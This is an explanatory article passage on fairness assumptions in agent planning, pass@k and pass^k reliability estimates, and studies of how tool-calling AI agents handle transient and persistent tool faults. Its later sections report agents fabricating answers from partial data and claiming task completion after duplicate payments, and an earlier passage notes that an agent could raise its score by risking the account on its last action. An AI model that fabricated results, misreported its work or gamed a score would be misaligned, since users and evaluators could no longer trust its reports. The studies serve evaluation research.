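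Fairness is a stricter condition in the combined environment than in the original one. On the alternating trace, the agent queries the service infinitely often in the state "idle, one half stored", and the service fails every time. That breaks the fairness rule for the combined state, so the algorithm ignores the trace and reports that the plan works. In the original environment, the service is in the same state, "idle", before every query, so the trace is fair and the plan fails on it.

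The method never misses a solution, because any plan that works under state-action fairness in the original environment also works in the combined one. But it can report a solution where none exists. Aminof and colleagues prove this by constructing a more elaborate goal for which the method fails with every correct tracker.

The method is sound with probabilities because the tracker is deterministic. It adds no randomness, so each set of traces has the same probability in both environments. The three papers' theorems are therefore correct if "fair" means stochastically fair.

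Aminof and colleagues also give a correct algorithm for state-action fairness. It treats planning as a game that the agent wins if the trace either achieves the goal or is unfair. In the worst case, its running time is doubly exponential in the length of the goal. No algorithm can avoid this, whether the environment is state-action fair, stochastically fair or adversarial.

The two kinds of fairness may differ in how the difficulty grows with the size of the environment's description. The problem is complete for exponential time under stochastic fairness. Under state-action fairness, it is at least that hard, but the best known upper bound is nondeterministic exponential time, which may be a larger class. The paper concludes that stochastic fairness is "better behaved".

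Splitting states can also make fairness weaker. van Glabbeek and Höfner describe two programs that share a number *y*, which starts at 1. One sets *y* to zero, and the other keeps adding 1 while *y* is positive. If the model has only two states, "positive" and "zero", fairness between transitions guarantees that *y* eventually becomes zero. If the model has a separate state for every value of *y*, the chance to set *y* to zero from each value comes up only once, so fairness no longer guarantees that *y* becomes zero, even though the programs are the same.

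A broader definition of fairness removes the disagreement with probability. In *Defining fairness in reactive and concurrent systems*, Völzer and Varacca (2012) define a general class of fairness properties that includes weak fairness, strong fairness and many others. They prove that, in a finite-state system, a property expressible in LTL has probability one exactly when it is a fairness property. So if a plan achieves an LTL goal with probability one, it always succeeds under some fairness assumption. For the upload, it would be enough to assume that every possible pair of consecutive outcomes keeps occurring if the agent keeps querying, but state-action fairness is too weak to guarantee this.

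### Why fairness doesn't help to rule out forbidden acts

Many requirements for agents are prohibitions, such as "the agent never deletes the database", or □¬deleted in LTL, where ¬ means "not". Computer scientists call these safety properties, in the narrow sense that any trace that violates one does so after finitely many steps, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. For example, restoring the deleted database from a backup doesn't change the fact that the agent broke the rule.

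"The document is eventually filed" is a liveness property. No finite trace can violate it, because the document might still be filed later. Baier and Katoen prove that every property of infinite traces combines a safety property with a liveness property. For example, "file the document without ever locking the account" combines a ban on locking the account with a requirement to eventually file the document.

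Fairness assumptions are often necessary for proving liveness properties, but Baier and Katoen show that realizable fairness assumptions make no difference to safety properties. A fairness assumption is realizable if every state the system can reach has at least one fair continuation. Under such an assumption, a system satisfies a safety property on all its fair traces if and only if it satisfies the property on all its traces.

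A property that holds on all traces also holds on the fair ones. For the converse, we show that if any trace contains a violation, some fair trace does too. If we cut the trace off just after the violation, the system can continue fairly from there, because the assumption is realizable. Fairness restricts only what happens infinitely often, so the finite beginning can't make the resulting trace unfair.

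For example, suppose an agent deletes the registry's database if it sees five timeouts in a row. A fair environment can still produce those five timeouts, because the registry can respond normally from then on. Assuming fairness therefore doesn't show that the database is safe.

State-action fairness always meets the theorem's condition. Aminof and colleagues note that any finite trace of a policy can be extended to a fair one. The environment only needs to rotate through the possible outcomes each time the agent repeats an action in the same state. Van Glabbeek and Höfner call the existence of such extensions feasibility and consider it necessary for any sensible notion of fairness.

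Baier and Katoen also give an example of what goes wrong without the condition. The system can repeat one action indefinitely in its starting state, but that action is no longer available once the system enters a forbidden state. An evaluator who assumes that the action occurs infinitely often therefore excludes every trace on which the system enters the forbidden state. The prohibition then appears to hold, even though the system can violate it.

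An evaluator could make a similar mistake by assuming that every document eventually gets filed, perhaps because this had always happened before. That assumption rules out every trace in which the account is locked, so the evaluator could "prove" that *force submit* never locks the account.

Whether an agent can violate a prohibition depends on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are. A violation takes finitely many steps, and if each has a positive probability, so does the whole sequence. An agent therefore obeys a prohibition with probability one only if a violation is impossible. Whether a violation is possible is the same under the stochastic, fair and adversarial assumptions, as long as they allow the same outcomes.

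These models of the environment can differ greatly in how often a violation would happen. If each call has a 10% chance of timing out, the agent that deletes the database after five timeouts will have its first five calls all time out in one run out of 100,000, on average. An opponent can make this happen in every run. State-action fairness doesn't specify a frequency. An evaluator therefore can't use the theorem to work out how likely a violation is, or how many test runs it would take to see one.

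Fairness can make a possible violation certain. Suppose an agent runs the same clean-up command every night from the same state, and one possible outcome is deleting the wrong database. If the agent never stopped, every fair trace would eventually include that deletion.

For a given agent, switching from an adversarial environment to a fair one can change the verdict on "the agent eventually files the document" from fail to pass, but it can't change the verdict on "the agent never locks the account". Assuming fairness also doesn't help the agent pass a task with a deadline. For example, "the agent files the document within ten submissions" is a safety property, like never locking the account, because ten failures are enough to violate it.

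## What does each assumption predict for an agent with limited time?

The fairness assumption puts no limit on how long an agent may take to succeed, but every evaluation has a deadline. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of how people build agents, describes modern agents as running in a loop with explicit limits on time, tokens and tool calls.

Runs often end because they reach these limits. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested a customer-support agent on simulated customers with different personalities, and 14 of the 19 conversations ran out of steps. A bill payment took three steps with an impatient customer, while an anxious customer kept asking for clarification and used up all 15 steps.

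### The filing task with a step limit

The table below gives each policy's chance of filing the document if the registry behaves randomly, followed by its result in the worst case.

| Policy | One action | Two actions | Three actions | Worst case with two or more actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force submit | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Fails |
| Submit until filed | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | Fails |
| Draft, then send | 0 | 1 | 1 | Succeeds |

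If the agent has time for only one action, forcing is the best choice, and drafting is useless because the agent never gets to send the draft. With two actions, drafting always works, even against an opponent.

Fairness doesn't help an agent meet a deadline, so the agent's worst case is the same in fair and adversarial environments. An evaluator therefore can't calculate a score from fairness alone.

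Suppose the evaluator wants "submit until filed" to fail in at most one run in a thousand. If each submission works with probability *p*, the agent needs enough submissions *n* to make (1 − *p*)ⁿ at most 0.001. It needs three submissions at a registry where *p* is 0.9, 66 where *p* is 0.1, and 6,905 where *p* is 0.001. All three registries are fair, but with a limit of 50 submissions, the agent would score nearly 100% on the first and about 5% on the last.

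A limit can also reward risky behaviour. Suppose the registry offers no drafts and the agent can take only two actions. Submitting twice works 99% of the time, while submitting once and then forcing works 99.5% of the time. Forcing is the better choice on the last action because the agent has no time left to retry. A pass/fail score treats an unfiled document and a locked account as the same failure, so an agent that knows its limit can improve its score by risking the account at the end.

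### Pass@k and pass^k

Evaluators often give an agent several attempts at the same task, where each attempt is a whole run from a fresh start. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ and all *k* succeed with probability *p*ᵏ. Two common measures follow from this:

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.
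- pass^k = *p*ᵏ is the probability that all *k* attempts succeed.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) uses pass@k for computer programs, where automatic tests can pick out a correct program from many wrong ones. In *τ-bench* (2024), Yao, Shinn and colleagues proposed pass^k for work such as customer service, where an agent has to succeed consistently.

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a pass@8 of more than 99.999% and a pass^8 of 17%. As *k* grows, pass@k approaches 100% for any agent with a nonzero chance of success, which is all that a weak plan requires, while pass^k approaches zero unless the agent succeeds with probability one.

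Pass^k doesn't test an agent against an opponent, although Bjarnason and colleagues call it a "pessimistic bound" on what a model can do. With a limit of ten actions, "submit until filed" fails in one run in ten billion if outcomes are random, so its pass^k is almost 100% for any practical *k*. If an opponent chose the outcomes, every run would fail.

The score also depends on which parts of the test can vary. In τ-bench, the databases always respond to the same call in the same way. The variation comes from two language models, the agent and the simulated customer. A high pass^k on this benchmark shows that an agent copes with different conversations, but not that it copes with timeouts.

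### Estimating both measures from a few runs

Evaluators don't know *p*, so they have to estimate pass@k and pass^k from recorded runs. If *c* out of *n* runs succeeded, the estimates that Yao and colleagues give for one task are:

pass^k ≈ C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, which is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. The first formula gives the fraction of all possible groups of *k* recorded runs in which every run succeeded. The second gives the fraction with at least one success.

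Agarwal and colleagues use the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten runs. There are 45 ways to choose eight of the ten runs, and only one of them leaves out both failures, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or about 2%. Treating 0.8 as the true success rate and calculating 0.8⁸ instead gives 17%.

The second method is called the plug-in estimate. It amounts to drawing eight runs from the ten and putting each one back before the next draw, so it can count the same success several times. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that this makes pass^k too high on average. To see why, suppose the agent's true success rate is 0.8, so its true pass^8 is 17%. An evaluator who runs it ten times could get any of these results:

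| Successes in ten runs | Probability | Counting estimate | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 27% | 20% | 43% |
| 8 | 30% | 2% | 17% |
| 7 or fewer | 32% | 0% | 6% or less |
| Average | | 17% | 29% |

Lucky results raise the plug-in estimate more than unlucky ones lower it, so its average is 29%. The counting estimate is right on average but unreliable after only ten runs. Agarwal and colleagues interpret the 2% as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, but the evidence is also compatible with a chance of 17% or more.

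In their own results, one extra failure cut the estimate of pass^8 by more than half. They ran a refund-eligibility task 16 times with each type of customer. The success rate ranged from 88% (14 successes) to 94% (15 successes), and the pass^8 estimate ranged from 23% to 50%.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* points out that the plug-in estimate of pass@k is too low on average. If one of ten runs succeeds, the counting estimate of pass@5 is 50% and the plug-in estimate is 41%. Plug-in estimates therefore tend to make an agent look both more reliable and less capable than it is. The first error reassures people who want to deploy the agent, and the second reassures people who worry about what it could do.

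Both methods give a pass@k of zero if every run fails, but Milletarì and Kundu warn that this doesn't prove the true success rate is zero. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing ten runs in a row. If it then made 50 attempts, it would have a 99.5% chance of succeeding at least once.

### What an average success rate hides

An agent might succeed in half of its runs on each of two benchmarks. On the first, it has a 50% chance of success on every task. On the second, it always succeeds on half the tasks and never succeeds on the others. With three attempts per task, its pass@3 is 87.5% on the first benchmark and 50% on the second. Its pass^3 is 12.5% on the first and 50% on the second.

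Evaluators therefore need to estimate pass@k and pass^k separately for each task and then average the results. Using the overall success rate in the formulas would treat both benchmarks like the first.

Real benchmarks are somewhere in between. In 2024, Yao and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of its attempts at retail tasks and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If every task had been equally difficult for the model, its pass^8 would have been only 2%.

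*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran newer models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as processing refunds and updating insurance claims.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by nine percentage points on single attempts, but by 30 points on pass^20. The pass^20 figures are probably too high, because Li and colleagues used plug-in estimates. Under this method, an agent that succeeds in 19 of 20 runs of a task gets 36% for that task instead of zero. This bias can't explain Qwen's result, because if Qwen had a 51.7% chance of success on every task, even the plug-in estimate would average only about 0.03%. Qwen must be much more likely to succeed at some tasks than others.

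Training can make an agent more reliable while barely changing what it can achieve in 20 attempts. Li and colleagues trained Qwen further on this kind of task, which raised its pass@1 from 51.7% to 60.8%. Milletarì and Kundu compared the two versions and found that the further-trained one had nearly the same pass@20 but higher estimates of pass^k. The training seems to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already do, without adding many new ones.

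Attempts made under shared conditions can produce the same pattern. Suppose the registry works all day on half the days and is down all day on the rest. Three attempts on the same day will all succeed or all fail, so pass@3 and pass^3 are both 50%, even though there is only one task. The formulas *p*ᵏ and 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ don't apply here because they assume independent attempts. Whether real attempts are independent depends partly on how long faults last.

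Uneven difficulty also affects the margin of error. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with randomly chosen success rates, running each task 20 times. The average success rate was 48%. Treating the 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct figure for generalising to other tasks of the same kind was 7.3 points. More runs would make the score on those 20 tasks more precise, but they wouldn't show how the agent would do on a new task.

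### Assumptions between fair and adversarial

Researchers have studied several ways to limit what an opponent can do. The table shows how these limits affect an agent that can submit the document three times.

| Assumption about the registry | Chance of filing within three submissions |
|---|---|
| Each submission works with probability 0.9 | 0.999 |
| Each submission works with a probability between 0.7 and 0.95 | At least 0.973 |
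| It times out at most twice during the run | 1 |
| It never times out more than twice in a row | 1 |
| It is fair | No guarantee |
| It is adversarial | 0 |

One option is to assume a limit on the number of faults. In *Fault Tolerant Planning*, Jensen, Veloso and Bryant distinguish an action's intended effect from the ways it can fail. An *n*-fault-tolerant plan reaches the goal as long as no more than *n* faults occur. They compare this to a plane with two engines, which can recover from the failure of one but may not survive the failure of both.

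To find such a plan, they add a fault counter to the state and allow new faults only while the count is below *n*. They can then use the ordinary algorithm for strong plans. In effect, the opponent decides when faults happen but can cause at most *n* of them.

Suppose a task needs ten successful tool calls, and the agent can repeat any call that fails. If at most two calls can fail, 12 calls are always enough. If each call instead has an independent 10% chance of failing, 12 calls are enough in 89% of runs and 15 calls in 99.8%. An adversary with no limit on faults could make the first call fail every time, so no number of calls would guarantee success.

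However, a policy can tolerate a limited number of faults and still fail in a fair environment, so a fault limit isn't simply a compromise between fairness and an adversary. The policy "submit, then force if that times out" tolerates one fault, because forcing is bound to work if the submission has already timed out. But a second fault would lock the account, so the policy isn't strong cyclic and can fail in a fair environment. Jensen and colleagues accordingly describe fault-tolerant plans as less demanding than strong cyclic plans but more demanding than weak ones.

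The choice of limit can change what a sensible agent does. Domshlak (2013), in *Fault Tolerant Planning*, a later paper with the same main title, describes a robot that must drive along roads where it may get a flat tyre, with one spare at each of two stops. If the planner allows for no flat tyres, the robot drives straight to its destination. If it allows for one, the robot picks up the spare on its route. If it allows for two, the robot first makes a detour to collect the other spare.

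Domshlak also shows that a fault limit can make planning easier. If each action has one intended effect and the limit is fixed, finding out whether a plan exists is no harder in the worst case than it is for planning without uncertainty.

A second option is to limit how long the environment can withhold an outcome. In *Finitary Fairness*, Alur and Henzinger consider programs that take turns, and point out that ordinary fairness lets the waits between a program's turns grow without limit. Similarly, a fair registry could time out once before it accepts the first document, twice before the second, three times before the third, and so on. Finitary fairness rules this out by requiring every run to have some limit on how many times in a row a program can miss its turn.

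They argue that this is more realistic because a scheduler, the program that decides whose turn it is, has limited memory. Suppose a scheduler has 100 internal states and can make a program wait for more than 100 turns. It must then return to an earlier state during the wait, so it could repeat that loop forever and never give the program a turn, which would be unfair. A fair scheduler with 100 states therefore can't make any program wait for more than 100 turns.

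This argument doesn't cover random environments. Alur and Henzinger note that a scheduler that flips a coin each time is fair with probability one, but also that, with probability one, its waiting times have no limit. If it runs forever, it will almost certainly produce losing streaks of every length. Finitary fairness therefore describes a registry with random timeouts poorly, even though it sounds like a mild assumption.

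To set a deadline, an evaluator also needs to know what the limit is. If the registry never times out more than twice in a row, a task's ten calls need at most 30 attempts, compared with 12 if only two faults can occur in the whole run. If the evaluator knows only that some limit exists, no deadline is safe. *Stochastic Games with Finitary Objectives* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn, 2009) explains that the definition leaves the limit open because designers usually don't know in advance what response time they can achieve.

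When the limit is unknown, finitary fairness often gives the same result as ordinary fairness. Alur and Henzinger prove that a program with finitely many states satisfies an LTL formula under finitary fairness exactly when it satisfies it under ordinary fairness. For example, the service that alternates between answers and failures meets finitary fairness, because neither outcome is ever missing twice in a row, but an agent that needs two answers in a row still never finishes its upload.

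A third option is to keep the probabilities but assume that the evaluator knows them only roughly. A Markov decision process is a model in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each outcome. Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, developed a robust version, in which the probabilities can take any value within a specified range and the agent plans for the worst case. *Multi-tier Automated Planning for Adaptive Behavior (Extended Version)* (2020) describes the usual approach to robust planning as a search for the best plan in the worst possible environment.

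Suppose a submission works with a probability between 0.7 and 0.95, forcing works with probability 0.95, and drafting isn't available. In the worst case, two submissions succeed with probability 1 − 0.3² = 0.91, so an agent with two actions does better by forcing. Three submissions succeed with probability 0.973, so with three actions retrying is better. If the evaluator instead assumed that a submission works with probability 0.9, retrying would look better even with only two actions.

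A wider range gives the opponent more power. If the range is a single number, the environment is random. If the range starts at zero, the opponent can block every submission. If the lowest value is above zero, an agent that retries without a time limit succeeds with probability one, even if the opponent picks a new value for every submission.

### How restarts change the task

Pass@k gives the agent a way to recover from failure, which none of these assumptions provide. Every attempt begins in the same starting state, so if the agent locks its account, the evaluator resets the registry and the agent tries again.

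Restarting turns any weak plan into a strong cyclic one, provided that each attempt has a time limit. Every attempt then ends, and a failed one returns the agent to the start, from which a weak plan can reach the goal. The goal therefore always stays within reach, as a strong cyclic plan requires. In a fair environment, "force submit, and restart if the account locks" always files the document eventually, but an opponent can prevent this by locking the account every time.

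This can make a reckless policy look better than a careful one. An agent that makes one forced submission per attempt has a pass@2 of 99.75%, while one that makes one ordinary submission per attempt has 99%, even though only the second agent could try again on a real registry.

A high pass@k is therefore useful only if the agent can restart outside the test and somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. Both are usually true when a model writes a program, because a programmer can test several versions and discard the ones that fail. They are less likely to be true when an agent pays refunds or changes insurance claims. Li and colleagues reset the task before every attempt and keep attempts from sharing records, because pass@k would otherwise be unreliable. A company can't do the same with its customers' accounts. Whether an attacker could start again depends on the target.

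Resets can also distort an ordinary success rate. Suppose an agent has to file 20 documents from one account and forces every submission. If the evaluation resets the registry after each attempt, the agent files 19 of them on average. On a real registry, the first lock stops all further filing, so it files only about 12 on average. Its success rate drops from 95% to 61%, although its policy and the probabilities are the same.

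## Do the tool failures that agents meet go away on retry?

An agent can rely on retries to succeed only if its environment is fair. Whether real tools are fair is an empirical question that no finite test can settle, so researchers study how long faults last. A transient fault can clear on retry, while a persistent fault recurs until something else changes, for example when an administrator restores a permission.

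A persistent fault doesn't technically violate fairness, because a permanently broken registry can only time out. Fairness seems to guarantee eventual success there only if the evaluator's model leaves the registry's condition out of the state. The practical question is how often failed calls come from permanently broken tools.

### The faults that developers report

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) studied this question using public bug reports for servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. In September 2025 they collected 1,774 open-source server repositories and downloaded up to 200 recent issues and proposed code changes from each. After filtering, 57,240 discussion threads remained.

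GPT-4o then labelled each thread with the kind of failure and how long it lasted. To check reliability, two researchers labelled 117 threads by hand. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 for the kind of failure and 0.80 for its persistence. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance.)

Most of the threads, 42,411, didn't describe a failure at all. Another 13,824 had a clear label for both the kind of failure and its persistence:

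| Persistence | Meaning | Threads | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | Recurs on every call until somebody fixes the cause | 12,616 | 91.3% |
| Intermittent | Comes and goes in bursts | 1,104 | 8.0% |
| Transient | Soon clears by itself | 104 | 0.75% |

"Permanent" here means "persistent". If agents met faults in these proportions, retrying would rarely help. But Iannillo and colleagues warn that issue trackers over-represent persistent failures, so the mix doesn't measure how often faults occur in operation. Developers have more reason to report a call that fails every time than one that fails once and can be retried.

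This bias could be large enough to reverse the result. If a permanent fault were about 121 times as likely as a transient one to end up in a thread, the two kinds would be equally common. That is quite possible, since a brief timeout may delay a developer by only a few seconds.

A second problem is that the threads count faults, not failed calls. One broken login can make thousands of calls fail, while a momentary overload may affect only a few. Permanent faults could therefore account for a larger share of failed calls than of faults. Measuring how often retries work would require logs from running services that show each failed call and the result of any retry.

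Iannillo and colleagues cite a study of 520 software faults from 18 NASA missions, which classed 61.4% as reappearing reliably under the same conditions. This supports the view that persistent faults are common, though the share is well below 91%.

### A test in which nearly every fault is permanent

Iannillo and colleagues used their mix to test agents in 1,350 runs, which combined two open models (with 20 and 120 billion parameters), three agent frameworks, 25 tasks, three random seeds and three conditions. In 450 of these runs, a program placed between the agent and its tools injected faults drawn from the mix. The average task score, assigned by a language model, fell from 8.08 out of 10 without faults to 3.23 with them.

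Once the program drew a permanent fault, it applied that fault to every later call, whichever tool the agent used. Permanent faults therefore made up 99.5% of the 1,905 faults that agents met. Transient and intermittent faults together occurred only nine times, so the experiment can't show how well agents handle faults that go away.

Most of the drop in score doesn't reflect poor recovery skills either. In the most common case, every tool returned an error for the rest of the run, so neither retrying nor switching tools could help. Any task that needed a tool was impossible from the first call, and even an ideal agent could only report the problem. The exceptions were tasks the agent could do from memory. One agent converted units without calling any tool, and the judge gave it 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task.

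After a failure, the agents called a different tool 57% of the time, called the same one again 21% of the time and otherwise stopped using tools. In 38 runs, they called the same failing tool at least three times in a row, and in one case they retried it 12 times. In the reasoning records that the researchers examined from one of the frameworks, the model never worked out whether a fault was permanent or transient. It typically guessed that it had sent the wrong parameters and tried again with a small change.

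### A test in which some faults clear

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) designed 30 tasks in which agents worked with real files, databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. They injected nine types of fault. Three were transient, and each retry had a 50% chance of working. The other six were persistent, and retries never worked.

The study tested four models over 2,100 runs with faults and compared each final answer with the truth. An answer counted as fabricated if the agent stated something wrong or unsupported as fact, and as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result.

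| Fault | Same call again | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Works half the time | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | Works half the time | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Database locked | Works half the time | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |
| Not found | Fails | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Script error | Fails | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Malformed output | Same corruption | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
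| Login required | Fails | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | Fails | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Partial data | Partial again | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |

Correct recovery ranged from 19% of runs for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, to 68% for DeepSeek-V4. Llama-3.1-8B also fabricated most often, in 26% of runs, and DeepSeek-V4 least often, in 6%. But Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated in 19% of runs even though it recovered in 63%, almost as often as DeepSeek-V4.

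Agents did about as well on the three transient faults as on three of the persistent ones, even though four retries would clear a transient fault 94% of the time. The agents must often have given up too early or failed the task for some other reason.

Every task was also designed with an alternative route, such as another source for the same data. A policy that only retries can therefore fail at a task the agent could have completed. An evaluator who assumed fairness would class "retry until it works" as a strong cyclic plan, but that plan never reaches the goal if the fault is persistent. An agent that switched to the alternative after the first error could succeed whether or not the fault was persistent.

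For persistent faults, Kaynar and colleagues also sorted the runs by how often the agent retried a call that had visibly failed:

| Retries | Runs | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1,322 | 45% | 21% | 34% |
| 2 | 84 | 19% | 12% | 69% |
| 3 or more | 129 | 11% | 7% | 82% |

Successful runs collect in the top row because an agent that quickly found the alternative route had no reason to keep retrying. That row also includes the runs with partial data, where the agent saw no error to respond to. The table therefore doesn't show that retrying makes agents honest or that it makes them fail.

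Whether a fault persists can depend on what the agent is able to do. In the main experiment, agents couldn't change file permissions. When they were allowed to, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on permission errors rose from 10% to 82%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 0% to 4%. Repeating the read never worked, but a capable agent could fix the permissions and then read the file.

### The test's designer decides whether retrying works

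A test can also make every fault transient, even by accident. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes a tool that records an agent's run, then reruns it with only one tool response changed. This makes it easy to see what the fault caused, but if the agent repeats the call, it gets the normal response.

Adding automatic retries to an agent based on Llama 3.3 70B raised the number of timeout scenarios it passed from three out of ten to all ten. Its result on permission errors improved by the same amount, although a real server would normally keep refusing a user who lacked permission.

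In the first of these three experiments, a retry almost never works. In the second, it works half the time for three of the nine fault types and never for the other six, and in the third it always works. The researchers' design determined each of these results. Other tests also set retry success by design, including the one by Rabanser and colleagues, which uses a fixed fault probability. An agent that retries a lot will look wasteful in the first experiment and excellent in the third, but neither score measures how useful its retries would be on the services it will actually use.

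### Faults that the agent doesn't notice

An agent retries only if it notices that something went wrong. In one run by Kaynar and colleagues, a tool returned half of the rows in a table without reporting an error. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750.

The planning results assume full observation, which means the agent always knows the current state. An agent can follow "submit until filed" only if it can tell whether the document has been filed, and "read until the table is complete" only if it can recognise a complete table. If complete and partial tables look the same, the agent has to act the same way in both cases, because a policy can only depend on what the agent observes.

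This is why partial data fits none of the three assumptions neatly. Suppose each read has a 10% chance of returning a partial table, and the agent totals whatever it receives first:

- If outcomes are stochastic, its total is wrong in 10% of runs. Extra time doesn't help, because the agent sees no reason to read the table again.
- If outcomes are fair, a complete table would eventually arrive if the agent kept reading. But the agent stops after one read, so fairness guarantees nothing.
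- If outcomes are adversarial, the first read is always partial and the total is always wrong. An agent that checked the number of rows would also fail to get the total, because the opponent would keep returning partial tables. A pass/fail score would treat this careful agent, which could at least report the problem, like the careless one.

Each of the three assumptions specifies which table arrives, but not whether the agent can tell which one it has received. If the agent knows how many rows to expect, it can count them and read the table again when some are missing. The three assumptions then apply to this policy as usual. Rereading works if the fault is transient, but the agent needs another source if the fault is persistent.

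Agents seldom made such checks. Kaynar and colleagues recorded 609 runs in which a tool returned partial data or malformed output. In 91% of them, the agent repeated the affected call at most once, and 28% of those runs ended in a fabricated answer. The researchers call this "silent ingestion".

One experiment tested whether the content of the tool's response caused fabrication by varying only that content and keeping the task, tool and timing the same. Agents fabricated answers in 35% of runs with partial data, compared with 16% when the tool returned a message that the data was unavailable. Telling agents never to invent a value reduced fabrication overall from 17% to 14%, but it didn't help with partial data. The numbers in those runs came from a tool, so using them did not appear to the agents to be inventing values.

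Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, separated the effect of noticing a fault from the effect of its persistence. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 basic tasks, and each can have a fault that is visible or hidden and transient or permanent. A visible fault returns an error message, while a hidden one returns a plausible but wrong result. Transient faults affect only the first call, so a single retry is enough. Recovery means retrying successfully, finding another route or correctly giving up. These are the average recovery rates for nine models that had been warned about tool failures:

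| | Visible fault | Hidden fault |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | 81% | 28% |
| Permanent | 38% | 18% |

Agents recovered more often from transient faults than from permanent ones. The difference was 43 percentage points when the fault was visible but only 10 when it was hidden. An agent benefits from a fault that would clear on the next call only if it makes that call.

Automatic retries also miss faults that don't return an error, because an error has to trigger them. In Mazumder and Lia's tests, one agent passed three of ten scenarios with outdated data when retries were on, and four when they were off. All five agents they tested did worst on faults in the data.

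### When a retry does harm

Sometimes an agent knows that a call failed but not whether the action took effect. Suppose half of the registry's timeouts happen after it has filed the document, so only the reply is lost. An agent that submits until it receives a confirmation will get the document filed at least once with probability one, but in about 5% of runs the registry will file it more than once.

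A duplicate document may be a nuisance, but a duplicate payment takes somebody's money. If the goal is to pay exactly once, a double payment is a dead end, even if the agent refunds it later. "Retry until confirmed" can lead to that dead end, so it is only a weak plan. "Never pay twice" is a safety property, so assuming fairness can't help show that the agent obeys it.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often agents make this mistake. The study ran nine models through 25,930 episodes with simulated services for billing, email, support tickets and other work, and kept a record of every action that took effect. The instructions told the agents to do everything exactly once. The six strongest models duplicated actions at very different rates, depending on what had happened out of their sight:

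| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Episodes with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply was lost | Timeout | 0.5% |
| It was still in progress and took effect 90 seconds later | Timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% |

In the first case, the models usually checked whether the action had taken effect before they tried again. In the second case, the same check found nothing because the original request was still in progress, so the models sent another, and both took effect. In the third case, they had no error to investigate.

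Li proves that checking can't solve the second problem unless the agent knows a limit on how long a request can stay in progress. Suppose a request times out. If it was lost, an agent that always completes its task must eventually send it again. Now suppose the request was only slow, and takes effect some time after the agent would have resent it. Until it takes effect, every check gives the same result as if the request had been lost. As with the partial table, the agent can't tell the two cases apart, so it resends the request in both, and in the second it causes a duplicate.

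If delays have a short, known limit, the agent can wait that long and then check. When every delay was 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking led to exactly one action in 99% of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour achieved this in only 84%. Evaluators face the same difficulty with finitary fairness, because knowing that some limit exists doesn't help them set a deadline.

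Idempotency keys are a more reliable solution. The agent attaches a unique label to its request, and the service carries out at most one request with that label, so resending the request is harmless. In planning terms, the key removes duplication from the possible outcomes of a retry. When Li made every service accept such keys, the share of episodes with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%.

The agent still has to use the same key each time. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a valid key and an unnecessary extra one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra one was labelled "Alternative key string", but in 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time.

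Safeguards against duplicate actions also don't show the agent whether an action took effect. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, interrupted tool calls with crashes and repeated requests. Actions took effect more than once in 117 of 200 trials without safeguards and in none with them. But when Xu kept the protection against duplicates and switched off the step that checks the outcome after a crash, the system couldn't determine in any of 100 trials whether the action had taken effect. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) acknowledges that checking is limited too, because the information the agent checks may be out of date.

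Evaluators can easily miss this kind of harm. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agents in Li's study reported completing the task. Those episodes would also pass a test that only checks whether the customer has paid. Retries built into the surrounding software can increase this harm, because they happen before the model sees an error. Everything happened exactly once in 72% of faulted episodes without these retries, but in only 50% after they were added.

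### Where a fairness assumption fits

Assuming fairness is reasonable when the agent can see the fault, the fault clears without outside help, and retrying is safe.

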